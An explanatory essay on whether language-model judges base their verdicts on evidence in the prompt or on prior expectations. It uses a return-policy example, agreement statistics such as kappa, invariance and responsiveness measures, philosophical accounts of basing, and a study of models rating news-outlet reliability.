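# How to tell whether a language model's evaluation rests on evidence or on a guess

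## Model judges, evidence and prior expectations

A model judge is a language model that people use to evaluate something, usually a text that another language model wrote. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026), guidance from nine countries and the European Union, defines "LLM-as-a-judge" as the use of large language models (LLMs) as graders in place of human graders. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) named the practice in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* and compared the models' verdicts with those of people. They used model judges because a travel blog post or a piece of advice can't be graded with an answer key, as a multiple-choice test can, and human graders are slow and expensive. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) describes other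 uses that developers have since found for judges, such as giving feedback while a model trains and labelling data.

A model judge will usually return a verdict even when the prompt lacks something a careful person would need to decide. The verdict may be based on the material under evaluation or on what texts of that kind are usually like, and the two can look identical.

### What judges do and what their prompts contain

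In the simplest task, the judge reads a question and an answer and gives the answer a score, commonly from 1 to 5 or from 1 to 10. In a comparison, it reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Some versions allow a tie, and some distinguish a tie between two good answers from a tie between two bad ones. To check a claim, the judge reads a source document and a sentence and decides whether the document supports the sentence. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) reproduces templates for all of these tasks, and the one for claim checking contains little more than a yes-or-no question, an article and a sentence.

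Ten systems make 45 pairs, so pairwise comparison takes much more work as systems are added. Scoring each answer separately avoids this, but Zheng and colleagues note that single scores may miss small differences between two answers and may shift when the judge model changes. A claim check makes no sense without the source, so whoever builds one has to supply it, but many judges score or compare answers with only the question and the answers in the prompt.

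The prompt is ordinary text with slots in it. A sample in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) first casts the model as an expert evaluator, then lists the criteria (helpfulness, accuracy and clarity) and a scale from 1 to 10. Next come slots for the question and the response, followed by an output format that puts the reasoning before the score. Other prompts add a rubric, which is a written list of criteria that often spells out what each score requires, or a reference answer for the judge to compare against.

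Gu and colleagues write the whole procedure as a formula:

$$\mathcal{E} \leftarrow P_{\text{LLM}}(x \oplus C)$$

Here *x* is the item under evaluation, *C* is everything else in the prompt, ⊕ joins them into one input, and *P* is the model's probability distribution over the texts that could come next. The model generates the evaluation, *E*, by sampling from that distribution, so the same prompt can yield different verdicts. A fact that appears in neither *x* nor *C* can affect the verdict only through *P*, that is, through what the model learned in training.

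Many relevant facts appear in neither. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) point out in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* that standard judge templates have no slot for the policy the judged system had to follow or for the tools it called.

### The coat and the return policy

Suppose a shop uses a language model to answer its customers. A customer asks how long she has to return a winter coat, and the model replies that she has 60 days, should keep the tags on, and will receive the refund on her original payment card. The reply is polite, specific and complete, but the shop's policy allows only 30 days.

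Now a judge receives the customer's question, the reply, and an instruction to decide whether the reply is accurate and helpful. It approves. Nothing in the text looks wrong, since a 60-day return window is an unremarkable thing for a shop to offer. Give the same judge the policy as well and the task becomes a comparison of two numbers, which it should have no trouble with. Kumar and colleagues call these the blind and the informed judge. The model and the instruction are the same in both, and the only difference is whether the prompt includes the material that the reply had to respect. (Their paper opens with a real case of this shape, an answer about the cost of adding a second floor to a house.)

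The evidence here is the reply and the policy, and a judge needs both to settle the matter. The prior is what the model expects before it reads the evidence, based on patterns it learned in training, such as that courteous replies with exact figures tend to be correct. The blind judge reads the reply, which is part of the evidence, but it can use only its prior to decide between 60 days and 30.

Going by the prior can be reasonable, because it is often right. Suppose that 95 of every 100 replies from the shop's model are accurate. A blind judge that approves everything will then be right 95% of the time. Most shops would be pleased with that record, but the judge will miss every error. The 95% reflects the accuracy of the shop's model and is almost no evidence of the judge's ability.

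A prior can also be real knowledge rather than a guess. Suppose the shop is a large chain whose 30-day rule appeared on many web pages in the judge's training data. The blind judge might then correctly reject the reply because it has in effect memorised the rule. But the number 30 appears nowhere in the prompt, so an auditor cannot trace the verdict to anything the judge was given. If the chain changed its policy last month, the same memory would produce a wrong verdict, quite possibly in the same confident wording.

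While building a test for safety judges, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, wanted requests that nobody could classify as safe or unsafe without knowing some recent slang term or event. Some judges still classified some of the requests correctly with no explanation supplied. The models may have seen the terms in training, or other words in the sentence may have given the answer away. A correct label alone doesn't show whether either of these happened or whether the judge understood the request.

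Putting the policy into the prompt does not fully solve this, because a judge can have the evidence and still follow its prior. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) reports that in question answering, judges often fail to apply a reference answer in their own prompt when it conflicts with what they learned in training. Alloula and colleagues describe this in Bayesian terms, as new evidence revising a prior belief by a larger or smaller amount. A policy line that allows 30 days should easily change the judgment of a model with no particular expectation about the shop, but it may hardly affect a model whose training included a thousand pages about the shop's old 60-day offer.

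A correct verdict can still be a guess, and three main criteria help show whether it is informed. First, the verdict depends on the evidence, so the judge that rejects the coat reply would have approved it if the policy had allowed 60 days. Second, the verdict stays the same when the instruction is reworded without changing its meaning. Third, a reader can trace the judge's reasons to the 30-day rule and check whether that rule decided the verdict.

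### Repeating, rewording and editing

People often report that a judge is "consistent", and the word covers several different experiments.

One check is to run the identical prompt again. Repeat agreement, the share of items that get the same verdict again, measures how much the judge's verdicts vary when the prompt does not change. Some of that variation comes from temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses each next word. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that outputs still vary at a temperature of zero, for reasons such as the way a provider batches requests from many users.

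Another experiment keeps the item the same and rewords the instruction. For example, "Decide whether this reply gives the customer accurate information" becomes "Judge whether what the customer learns from this reply is correct". The judge's stability is how often its verdict stays the same across such rewordings. The rewording has to keep the question's meaning the same, which is harder than it sounds. If "helpful" replaces "accurate", a different verdict may be justified.

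An edit to the judged item may or may not change the correct verdict. If the reply now reads "You've got 60 days to send the coat back", the tone has changed but the error remains, so a judge of accuracy should still reject it. The judge's invariance is the share of such harmless edits that leave its verdict unchanged. If the reply now offers 30 days, it is correct and the judge should accept it. Changing the verdict when the correct verdict changes is called responsiveness. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, stress that the size of an edit doesn't show which kind it is, since changing a single digit can reverse the correct verdict and rewriting a paragraph can leave it the same. Whether an edit is relevant also depends on the criterion. Making the coat reply curt should matter to a judge of tone but not to a judge of accuracy.

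The blind judge could do very well on most of these checks. It approves the reply on a second run, and again when the instruction is reworded or the reply is written in a chattier style. It also approves when the reply offers 30 days. Only this last check shows that its verdict doesn't depend on the number, because the verdict should have changed from a rejection to an approval.

### Reliability and validity

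Social scientists have long called this the distinction between reliability and validity. An instrument is reliable if it gives the same result under the same conditions, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. Chehbouni and colleagues link poor reliability to random error, which scatters results across repeated measurements, and poor validity to systematic error, which pushes results in one direction.

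Taking a majority vote over many runs will correct a judge's errors on the coat reply if its verdicts scatter around the right answer. But if the judge approves the reply because it was not given the policy, a hundred runs will produce a hundred approvals, and the vote will make the mistake look better supported.

Chen and colleagues give the example of a thermometer stuck at one reading, which is perfectly stable but doesn't measure the temperature. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) give an equivalent example for comparisons in *Reliability without Validity*, where a judge that always prefers whichever answer comes first would get a perfect score for repeat agreement. Zheng and colleagues (2023) made their judge more consistent by changing the prompt, but cautioned that "high consistency may not imply high accuracy".

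A judge still needs to be reliable, because one that approves and rejects the same reply at random is no use for deciding about that reply, however accurate it is on average. Reliability is necessary but not sufficient. People are tempted to treat it as sufficient, probably because it is so easy to measure by repeating a prompt, without an expert, a policy document or a correct answer.

Validity takes more work to establish, and its meaning varies with the task. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025), which is about search engines, counts an evaluator as valid when its measurements align with human intuition and capture how useful the results are to real people. That definition suits a question like which of two search results is more relevant. It works less well for the coat example, because ten customers might all find the 60-day reply convincing even though the policy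 allows 30. When a document settles the answer, human opinion can be a poor substitute for checking the document.

### Agreement beyond chance

Whether the comparison is between two runs of a judge or between a judge and a human expert, the obvious number to report is the percentage of items on which the two agree. That number flatters any judge that gives one verdict most of the time. Suppose a judge grades 200 support replies twice and approves 180 of them in each run:

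| | Second run approves | Second run rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **First run approves** | 165 | 15 |
| **First run rejects** | 15 | 5 |

The runs agree on 170 of 200 replies, or 85%, which is only three percentage points more than expected by chance. If two runs each approved 90% of replies at random, both would approve 81% of the replies (0.9 × 0.9) and both would reject 1% (0.1 × 0.1), so they would agree on 82%.

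Cohen's kappa expresses this as a single figure. With *p<sub>o</sub>* for the observed agreement and *p<sub>e</sub>* for the agreement expected by chance,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.85 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.17$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. For a shop that wants to catch bad replies, the kappa of 0.17 is less misleading than the 85% agreement, because the table shows that the second run rejected only five of the 20 replies the first run rejected. If each run had approved half of the replies instead of nine in ten, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 85% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.70.

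Real data can be more lopsided than this. *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026) compares the stages at which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models failed when recommending products and services, and finds 95.1% agreement. About 96% of each company's failures fell into the same stage, so chance alone would give 93.0% agreement, and kappa is 0.29. The gap between raw agreement and kappa is often smaller. In one study that *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviews, raw agreement between judge and experts was 0.80 and kappa was 0.59.

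Kappa can also be low when two raters agree on almost every item, because a few disagreements lower it sharply if nearly all the items deserve the same label. For this reason, *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports the raw percentage agreement beside it. Kappa stops working when every item has the same correct label. Norman and colleagues describe a benchmark of answer pairs whose standard loading program always puts the better answer first. The correct label is then always "first", so observed agreement equals chance agreement, and even an excellent judge gets a kappa of zero.

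Kappa removes the agreement that comes from how often each rater uses each label, but not the agreement that comes from a shared habit. If a judge rejects every reply with a spelling mistake and approves all the others, two runs of it will agree perfectly and kappa will be 1, even though the return policy played no part in the verdicts. A kappa between two runs therefore measures reliability. To measure validity, we have to compare the judge's verdicts with gold labels, which are answers taken as correct. For the coat, somebody has to look up the policy to get that label.

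## What a verdict must do to count as based on evidence

Suppose the assistants at two shops answer the same question with identical replies, saying that a coat can be returned within 60 days. One shop allows 60 days, and the other allows 30. A judge that sees only the question and the reply receives the same text in both cases, so it has the same probability, *q*, of approving each reply. It is right about the first shop with probability *q* and about the second with probability 1 − *q*, so its average accuracy is one half whatever *q* is. A more capable model given the same text might have a different *q*, but its average accuracy would still be one half.

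### What reaches the judge

Kumar and colleagues trace this limit to the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory: no processing of a signal can add information about its source that the signal lacked. They also state what a judge would have to see. Let *w* be the material a reply had to respect, *y* the reply and *a*(*y*, *w*) the correct verdict. A map *h*, which stands for whatever version of *w* reaches the judge, is adequate if

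$$h(w) = h(w') \;\Rightarrow\; a(y,w) = a(y,w') \quad \text{for every } y$$

In words, two policies may look the same to the judge only if no reply would be right under one and wrong under the other. The blind judge fails this condition because all policies look the same to it. A judge doesn't necessarily need the whole policy, though. If customers only ask about coats, it doesn't need the paragraph on gift cards. But the condition must hold for every *y*. A note reading "less than 60 days" would be enough to reject the 60-day reply, but it doesn't distinguish a 30-day policy from a 45-day one, and a reply that offers 45 days is right only under the second.

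Kumar and colleagues take the condition from a theorem about regulators, such as thermostats, and concede that the theorem concerns how predictable an outcome is rather than how good it is. The argument about the two shops depends only on the fact that identical inputs get identical treatment, not on the theorem.

World knowledge is a second channel, but a model can use it to tell the two cases apart only if the prompt names the shop. Otherwise the model has no way to know which policy to recall. Kumar and colleagues call this channel partial and unreliable. It can't supply a policy that the shop never published, and it can do harm. In one of their experiments, a blind judge did worse when its prompt included the question, perhaps because the model recalled an answer to the question and graded against it. The two prompts also differed in wording, so the cause isn't certain.

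### Invariance and responsiveness

Access is a condition on the prompt. A judge can have everything it needs and make no use of it, so the verdicts need conditions of their own. Chen and colleagues propose two, invariance and responsiveness, and define both as probabilities. Write *J*(*x*) for the judge's verdict on item *x* under a fixed criterion, and *T* for an edit. The set *T<sub>I</sub>* contains edits that preserve the correct verdict and *T<sub>C</sub>* contains edits that change it. Then

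$$S(J) = \Pr_{x,\;T \in T_I}\big[J(Tx) = J(x)\big], \qquad R(J) = \Pr_{x,\;T \in T_C}\big[J(Tx) \neq J(x)\big]$$

*S* measures invariance and *R* measures responsiveness. Both depend on which items and edits the tester chose, so neither number means much without a description of the edits. Chen and colleagues have human annotators decide which set each edit belongs to, since otherwise the experiment would only compare one model with another. The decision isn't always obvious, because an edit such as inserting "as is well known" can look harmless but add a claim.

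Take a corrected version of the coat reply. It offers 30 days from purchase, asks the customer to keep the tags on and promises a refund to the original card, and the shop's policy agrees on every point. Ten harmless edits make the reply chattier, turn it into bullet points, write "thirty" for "30", and so on. Ten relevant edits make it false, for example by offering 60 days, or store credit, or returns with or without tags. Three judges might do as follows:

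| Judge | Verdict stays after a harmless edit | Verdict changes after a relevant edit | (*S*, *R*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the policy | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 | (0.9, 0.8) |
| Always approves | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | (1, 0) |
| Flips a coin | about 5 of 10 | about 5 of 10 | about (0.5, 0.5) |

The policy reader wrongly rejected the bulleted version and approved two false replies, one that allowed 30 working days and one that counted from delivery. The coin-flipper scores about one half on both measures because two flips agree half the time, however the text changed between them. A test of invariance alone would rank the judge that always approves first. In Chen and colleagues' measurements, seven judges averaged 0.945 for *S* and 0.319 for *R*, which is closer to that judge's scores than to the policy reader's.

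Ten edits of each kind keep the arithmetic simple, but a real test needs many more, because eight successes in ten give a 95% confidence interval for *R* of about 0.49 to 0.94.

### Why one number can mislead

Chen and colleagues prove that *S* and *R* are independent, meaning that a judge can have any pair of values between 0 and 1. Harmless and relevant edits form separate sets, so one can define a judge that keeps its verdict with probability *s* on the first set and changes it with probability *r* on the second. Such a judge would have to recognise which kind of edit it faced, so the proof shows only what is possible, not how real judges behave. But it does mean that no number of experiments showing that a judge ignores length, layout and tone can establish a minimum for its responsiveness to relevant edits.

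For any one judge, the two measures often trade off. If a judge gives scores and the tester picks the cut-off for approval, moving the cut-off can raise *R* and lower *S*. One judge may therefore look more responsive than another only because its default cut-off makes its verdicts change easily. To correct for this, Chen and colleagues ask every judge for a score, set the cut-offs themselves, and compare judges at the same level of invariance.

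Combining the measures into one score can let a judge pass without reading anything. Under a weighted mean, λ*S* + (1 − λ)*R*, a judge that always approves scores λ. If a tester cares mostly about invariance, sets λ to 0.8 and requires 0.75 to pass, that judge passes with 0.8, while a judge with an *S* of 0.7 and an *R* of 0.9 fails with 0.74.

Chen and colleagues conclude that no single summary can distinguish a valid judge from a broken one, which seems too strong. If a judge's verdicts don't depend on the item, they stay the same equally often after edits that matter and edits that don't, so *R* equals 1 − *S*. This is true of a judge that always approves and of one that flips a coin. An equally weighted mean of *R* and *S* gives every such judge exactly 0.5, so any higher pass mark excludes them all. The mean does hide which kind of fault a judge has. A judge with *R* = 0.95 and *S* =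 0.65 averages 0.8, as does one with the values reversed, but the first misses about a third of the changes that matter and the second reacts to about a third of those that don't.

Neither measure shows whether a verdict is correct. *R* counts any change, so a judge that approved every false reply and rejected every true one would score a perfect (1, 1). Comparing the judge's verdicts on the unedited items with gold labels solves this for yes-or-no verdicts, because if a correct verdict changes after a relevant edit, the new verdict must also be correct. It doesn't solve it for scores from 1 to 10, because a drop from 9 to 8 counts as a change even if the score should have fallen further.

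### Having a reason and using it

The edits so far changed only the reply, so they show whether the verdict depends on the reply but not what the judge compared the reply with. A judge that learned a chain's 30-day rule in training could give the same scores as the policy reader without using the policy in its prompt. The policy would then support verdicts it hadn't helped produce.

Philosophers have long studied the same problem in people, who can have a good reason for a belief but hold it for a bad one. *The Epistemic Basing Relation*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines basing as the relation between a belief and the reason for which the person holds it. Philosophers generally think that a justified belief must be based on a reason.

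On most accounts of basing, a belief is based on a reason when the reason causes or sustains it. The usual objection is that a reason can cause a belief in the wrong way. In Alvin Plantinga's example, someone suddenly sees Sylvia, gets rattled, spills hot tea and comes to believe that their leg hurts. Seeing Sylvia helped cause that belief, but it isn't evidence for it.

Something similar could happen with a judge. A long policy in legal prose might make it stricter about everything, so that it rejects the 60-day reply without comparing any numbers. Removing the policy would then change the verdict even though the judge never checked the reply against the 30-day limit. A tester could detect this by changing the policy's 30 to 60, because the verdict would stay the same.

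Kevin McCain answers Plantinga by counting only direct causes and defining a cause by intervention. Roughly, *X* causes *Y* if changing *X* would change *Y* in a regular way. This excludes the Sylvia case because the pain comes in between. It also excludes the early steps of any long inference, which is awkward for a judge that writes out "policy 30, reply 60" before its verdict. On McCain's account, the verdict would depend on the policy but be based only on the written comparison. For auditing a judge, it seems better to keep the intervention test but not require causes to be direct. The tester changes the words in the policy that bear on the reply, leaves the policy's length, tone and layout alone, and checks whether the verdict changes accordingly.

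Keith Lehrer argued against causal accounts with the example of a superstitious lawyer. The lawyer believes that his client didn't commit a certain murder because the cards say so. He then finds a complicated argument that proves it, and he sees that it does. But he wants so badly for the murderer to have been caught that only his faith in the cards sustains the belief. Lehrer thought that the argument could give the lawyer knowledge even though it doesn't cause the belief. Alvin Goldman found this unconvincing, and his view is surely safer to apply to a judge, because a sound argument that has no effect on the verdict can't prevent a mistake when the cards are wrong.

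Other accounts fit Lehrer's view better. Doxastic accounts require only that the person regard the reason as a good one. Bondy (2017), in *Epistemic basing relation*, also lists an account that depends on what people would say if asked for their reasons. A judge whose rationale quotes the policy would come close to meeting that standard even if the policy had not affected the verdict, so rationales need their own tests.

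Bondy's list includes a dispositional account that is easier to apply. On this account, a belief is based on a reason if the person is disposed to revise or give up the belief if they lose the reason. This is hard to check in people, because someone who has read a document can't return to the state they were in before reading it. But each new run of a language model starts from the same state, as Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) point out in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, so a tester can change one line of the prompt and run the judge again.

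Herrmann and Levinstein set out what an internal state of a model would need in order to count as a belief, which is a deeper matter than a verdict. The state must be accurate on settled facts, coherent (including across rephrasings), uniform across subjects, and used, meaning that it helps determine what the model writes. They give evidence that accuracy and coherence can mislead when taken alone. One earlier method for reading truth and falsehood off a model's internal state was over 80% accurate on common facts, but only 40% to 60% accurate once the test included sentences with "not".

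A tester can check coherence without knowing the answers. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but it must be either even or odd. But a model could be just as coherent if it tracked what most Westerners believe rather than what is true. To test whether the model uses an internal state, a researcher has to alter that state and check whether the answers get worse.

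Chacón Sartori (2026) argues in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* that language models' outputs systematically lack proper basing. In his experiments on compiler optimisation, only 41% of a model's explanations matched what happened, but about 72% of its actions succeeded. When the task was to tune the settings for training another model, 90% of the diagnoses were right but only 60% of the actions worked. The compiler result suggests that something other than the stated explanation determined the actions. The tuning result is weaker evidence for his claim, because an action based on a correct diagnosis can still fail, as medical treatments sometimes do.

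### Tracking the truth

Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge puts the matter in terms of what would have happened otherwise. In *Knowledge and Scepticism* (Nozick, 1988), a person knows that *p* if *p* is true, the person believes it, and two further conditions hold:

- If *p* were false, the person would not believe it.
- If *p* were true, the person would believe it.

The last condition covers situations slightly different from the actual one, so it isn't redundant for someone who already believes a truth. In a case that Nozick takes from Gilbert Harman, newspapers report a dictator's death and later falsely deny it. One person misses the denials and goes on believing the truth. Nozick says this person doesn't know that the dictator is dead, because they would have believed the denial, as everyone else did, if they had read a later edition.

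The condition about falsehood is now called sensitivity, as Becker and Black explain in *The resilience of sensitivity*. It resembles *R*, which Chen and colleagues call "construct sensitivity", while the condition about truth resembles *S*. But *R* covers only changes to the reply, with the policy held fixed. Nozick's condition also covers cases where the shop's policy is different, so the prompt contains a different number and the verdict should follow that number. A full test therefore has to edit the policy as well as the reply.

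Many philosophers prefer a rival condition called safety, which requires that a belief be true in all nearby situations where the person holds it. The two conditions give different results for the judge that always approves. If the shop's assistant copies the return window from a locked template, its replies could hardly be wrong, so the judge's approvals are safe, but they are still insensitive because the judge would approve a wrong reply too. Becker and Black report John Greco's argument that safety is the better mark of a good informant, which may be right. But a shop runs a judge to catch wrong replies, and here the judge's approvals are safe only because the template is reliable.

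The best-known objection to sensitivity concerns closure, the principle that a person who knows something can also come to know what they know it entails. A judge with the policy page can track the fact that the shop allows 30 days, because a different policy would normally mean a different page. That fact entails that the page isn't left over from before a switch to 60 days. The judge can't track this, because an outdated page would also show 30 days. Critics count such results against Nozick, but the result seems right as a description of a judge. Edits to the prompt can show that a verdict depends on the page, but not that the page is current.

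### A correct verdict from memory

For the chain mentioned earlier, whose 30-day rule appeared all over the web, a judge with no policy in its prompt can reject 60 days, accept 30 and ignore changes of tone. Its *S* and *R* could then both be 1, but it is harder to say whether its verdicts are based on evidence.

People hold many beliefs this way. Most can't remember how they learned that tigers are native to Asia, but the belief still seems obviously justified. One explanation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy connects with Goldman, is that the belief is still based on the forgotten reason that first caused it. But some philosophers hold that a belief can't be justified if the person no longer has any reason for it.

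*Grounding Without Corrective Control* (Reynolds, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of answerability. An output has derivative answerability if training preserved the effects of corrections that people once made against the facts. It has live answerability if a new discrepancy can still affect the output. A memorised return policy can have at most the derivative kind, because nothing that happens after training reaches the model unless somebody supplies it. Training doesn't guarantee even derivative answerability. Dense propaganda can leave traces in a model that last as long as those of careful measurement, so it matters what people were correcting the text against.

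Nozick's sensitivity condition leads to a similar answer, which depends on how the rule might have been different. If the chain had always allowed 60 days, the judge would have learned that from the web, but if the chain had changed the rule last week, the judge would have missed the change. Memory can therefore track the boiling point of water about as well as a document does, but it tracks return policies poorly because shops revise them. The judge's verdict on the coat might even count as knowledge, but it still isn't an informed verdict on the material in the prompt, even with good scores for *S* and *R*.

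### Evidence that confirms what the judge expected

Suppose the prompt now includes the chain's policy, which says 30 days, as the model already expected, and the judge rejects the 60-day reply. Deleting the policy wouldn't change the verdict, because the judge would reject the reply from memory alone, so the deletion can't show whether the judge had used the policy. Philosophers call this overdetermination. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is a table with four corner legs and a fifth in the middle, which either the four or the one could hold up. Nozick uses such cases to separate causation from sensitivity, since one thing can cause another even when a back-up would have had the same effect.

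A better test removes the back-up. Marshall Swain's account of basing depends, roughly, on whether a reason would have caused the belief if the actual cause had been absent. A tester can't easily delete one memory from a model, but can invent a shop the model has never encountered and give that shop the same policy.

The tester can also change the policy to 60 days so that it conflicts with the judge's memory. If the judge then approves the 60-day reply, the policy can override its memory. If it still rejects the reply, the policy isn't determining the verdict. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) suggests that models have trouble with such conflicts, since they were confident and accurate when given true evidence but responded inconsistently to conflicting evidence. A test set that contains only expected policies, however large, can't distinguish judges that read the policy from judges that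 guess. However, an unexpected number may influence the judge when an expected one would not, so the conflict test shows whether the judge can use a policy, not whether it did so in the original run.

A judge's probabilities can show an effect that its yes-or-no verdict does not. Suppose memory alone makes the judge 80% sure that the reply is wrong, which is odds of 4 to 1. Suppose also that a line allowing 30 days is 99 times as likely to appear in the policy if the reply is wrong as if it is right. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by 99, giving 396 to 1, or about 99.7%. The judge should reject the reply with or without the policy, but seeing that line should make it more confident. If it reports 80% either way, its verdict is correct, but the policy has not affected its stated confidence.

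## Same verdicts, different criteria: comparing models with human evaluators

The usual way to check a judge is to see whether it agrees with people. This requires only a set of items that people have already rated, with no edits to the prompt. Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) did this for news outlets in *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, and also tried to compare how models and people reach their verdicts.

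Their gold labels came from two organisations that rate news sites by set rules. NewsGuard labels an outlet reliable or unreliable after assessing its accuracy, editorial standards and transparency. Media Bias/Fact Check grades an outlet's credibility as low, medium or high.

### Six models and 2,286 home pages

Loru and colleagues started with 7,715 English-language outlets, downloaded the home pages they could reach and stripped out scripts and menus. They kept the 2,286 outlets that all six models classified in the required format. NewsGuard rates 1,188 as reliable and 1,098 as unreliable. The six models, all now old, were GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Mistral Large 2, DeepSeek V3, Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 3.1 405B.

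The preprint of the study, *Decoding AI Judgment* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025), includes the prompt. The prompt contains the home page and an instruction to judge "solely on the contents of the webpage", but no definition of reliability. Loru and colleagues call the test closed-book for that reason, which is a little confusing, since the model did have a page to read. A home page also normally carries the newspaper's name, so the model could draw on what it had learned about that newspaper in training.

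The six models agreed with NewsGuard on 85% to 97% of the unreliable outlets. They did worse on the reliable ones, where Llama 4 Maverick wrongly called 35% unreliable and GPT-4o mini 32%. Media Bias/Fact Check had graded 916 of the outlets, and the models often matched more than 90% of its low and high grades. GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick called about three quarters of the medium outlets unreliable, while Gemini split them more evenly. Neither "reliable" nor "unreliable" is the right label for a medium outlet, so these differences mostly reflect each model's threshold for calling an outlet unreliable.

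Among outlets that NewsGuard considers reliable, the models rejected right-leaning ones more often than centrist or left-leaning ones. Loru and colleagues found this by drawing 40 outlets from each combination of NewsGuard's political and reliability labels, counting the errors, and repeating the draw 10,000 times. They suspect the cause is training data in which extremist rhetoric and misinformation often occur together, rather than partisan preference. A model may then also mark down legitimate right-leaning journalism that shares some of the vocabulary.

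In another test the models saw only an outlet's web address. This measures memory, because a correct rating has to come from what the model learned about that outlet or about outlets with similar names. Loru and colleagues report the results as F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if a judge finds most of the outlets that deserve a label and rarely gives that label to others. Gemini scored 0.86 with the home page and 0.78 with the address alone, and GPT-4o mini scored 0.79 and 0.77. If F1 refers to the label "reliable", a judge that called all 2,286 outlets reliable would score 0.68.

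### Fifty people and one model

For the comparison with people, Loru and colleagues used only Gemini 2.0 Flash. They ran it as a chain of agents, which are separate calls to the model with separate tasks. The first agent received the outlet's web address, but none of its pages, and six criteria in random order. It ranked the criteria and kept five. Two more agents fetched the home page and up to two articles. Five others each scored one criterion from 1 to 5 and wrote an explanation, and a final agent read their assessments and labelled the outlet reliable or unreliable.

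Fifty Italian-speaking volunteers with no training in credibility assessment followed the same steps. Each chose five criteria and then browsed six Italian news sites under a time limit, in a session of 15 to 20 minutes. Together they rated 37 outlets, but the agents could rate only 27 of them because the other sites blocked their requests.

Almost all the volunteers and almost all the model's runs ranked factual accuracy first. The model consistently ranked transparency about ownership among its top three criteria, while the volunteers rarely chose it, often ranked it last, and gave more weight to manipulative language and professional writing. The verdicts also differed, with the agents rejecting 77% of the outlets that the volunteers called reliable. The agents rejected every outlet that NewsGuard considers unreliable but had trouble recognising the reliable ones, and the volunteers' verdicts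 had no meaningful relation to NewsGuard's.

"Same verdicts, different criteria" therefore combines two results. The six models mostly reached the experts' verdicts, but the study included no observations of the experts at work. Both Gemini's criteria and its verdicts differed from those of untrained volunteers. On ownership, as Loru and colleagues acknowledge, Gemini's ranking was closer to the practice of professional fact-checkers, while the volunteers relied more on style. This fits poorly with the claim that people judge the content and models judge the surface.

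### Epistemia

Loru and colleagues call the danger *epistemia*, "the illusion of knowledge that emerges when surface plausibility replaces verification". In *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence* (Scientific American, 2026), Walter Quattrociocchi, who coordinated the research, gives the example of a doctor who has read millions of patient reports but never encountered a body. The diagnoses would sound right, and many presumably would be, but a patient who learned how the doctor reached them would lose confidence.

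This is worth taking seriously because people read a reliability rating as a sign that somebody has checked the outlet. If a model instead relies on the outlet's name, or on words that tend to appear on bad sites, it will agree with the experts as long as reputation and vocabulary go together with quality. A respected newspaper that a propagandist bought last month would keep its good rating, and a careful right-leaning newspaper might never get one. The political pattern in the errors is what one would expect from such a model. High average agreement can hide these failures because most outlets are easier cases.

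The models' keywords also suggest this. Each model listed words that summarised the home page and words from the page that it presented as decisive for the rating. The summaries of reliable and unreliable outlets overlapped a good deal, so the two groups seem to cover similar topics. The supposedly decisive words differed much more. "Local news" was prominent for reliable outlets, and "trump", "biden" and "deep state" were prominent for unreliable ones, although a president's name is poor evidence that an outlet is unreliable.

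Quattrociocchi and colleagues turn this into a general theory in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They describe language models as systems that complete patterns and don't form beliefs, and they list seven differences from human judgment, including grounding, experience and causal reasoning. On this theory, epistemia persists even when a model's outputs are accurate. A claim of epistemia is therefore about how a verdict was produced, and agreement with experts can't confirm or refute it.

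Cabitza and Colombo (2026), in *Beyond Epistemia*, accept the warning but object to the comparison behind it. The theory gives the human a body, colleagues, institutions and a stake in the outcome, but leaves out the retrieval tools, instructions and users that surround a model in practice. They point out that a telescope doesn't perceive anything either, yet astronomers learn from it because they have procedures for checking and interpreting what it shows. Procedures matter for human evaluators too, as the volunteers in Rome showed. Working alone for 15 to 20 minutes, they agreed with NewsGuard no better than chance, whereas NewsGuard's own raters follow written rules.

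### From stated criteria to causes

The researchers state their finding more strongly in some places than in others. The preprint's abstract says that lexical associations and statistical priors "replace contextual reasoning", while the published paper's abstract says only that they "could influence evaluations", though its conclusion makes a stronger claim. Sapienza University's press statement, *The illusion of judgement in Large Language Models* (2025), says without qualification that models work by lexical association and not by critical reasoning. The Scientific American article describes a comparison of 50 people with six models, but the published comparison with those 50 people used only one model.

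The data support only the cautious wording. The volunteers and the model both ranked their criteria before examining any of the sites. Such a ranking is a general statement about what matters in news, and someone who ranks ownership last may still reject a site after learning who owns it. Loru and colleagues also note that the volunteers' rankings varied more than the model's, but that is to be expected when comparing 50 different people with repeated runs of one model.

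The prompt asked for the rating before the keywords, and a language model writes its output in order, so the keywords can't have helped produce the rating. They may still describe what produced it, but checking that requires separate tests of the judge's written reasons. Besides, a fact-checker who had spent a week investigating a conspiracy site would probably also use the words "conspiracy" and "misinformation" to describe it.

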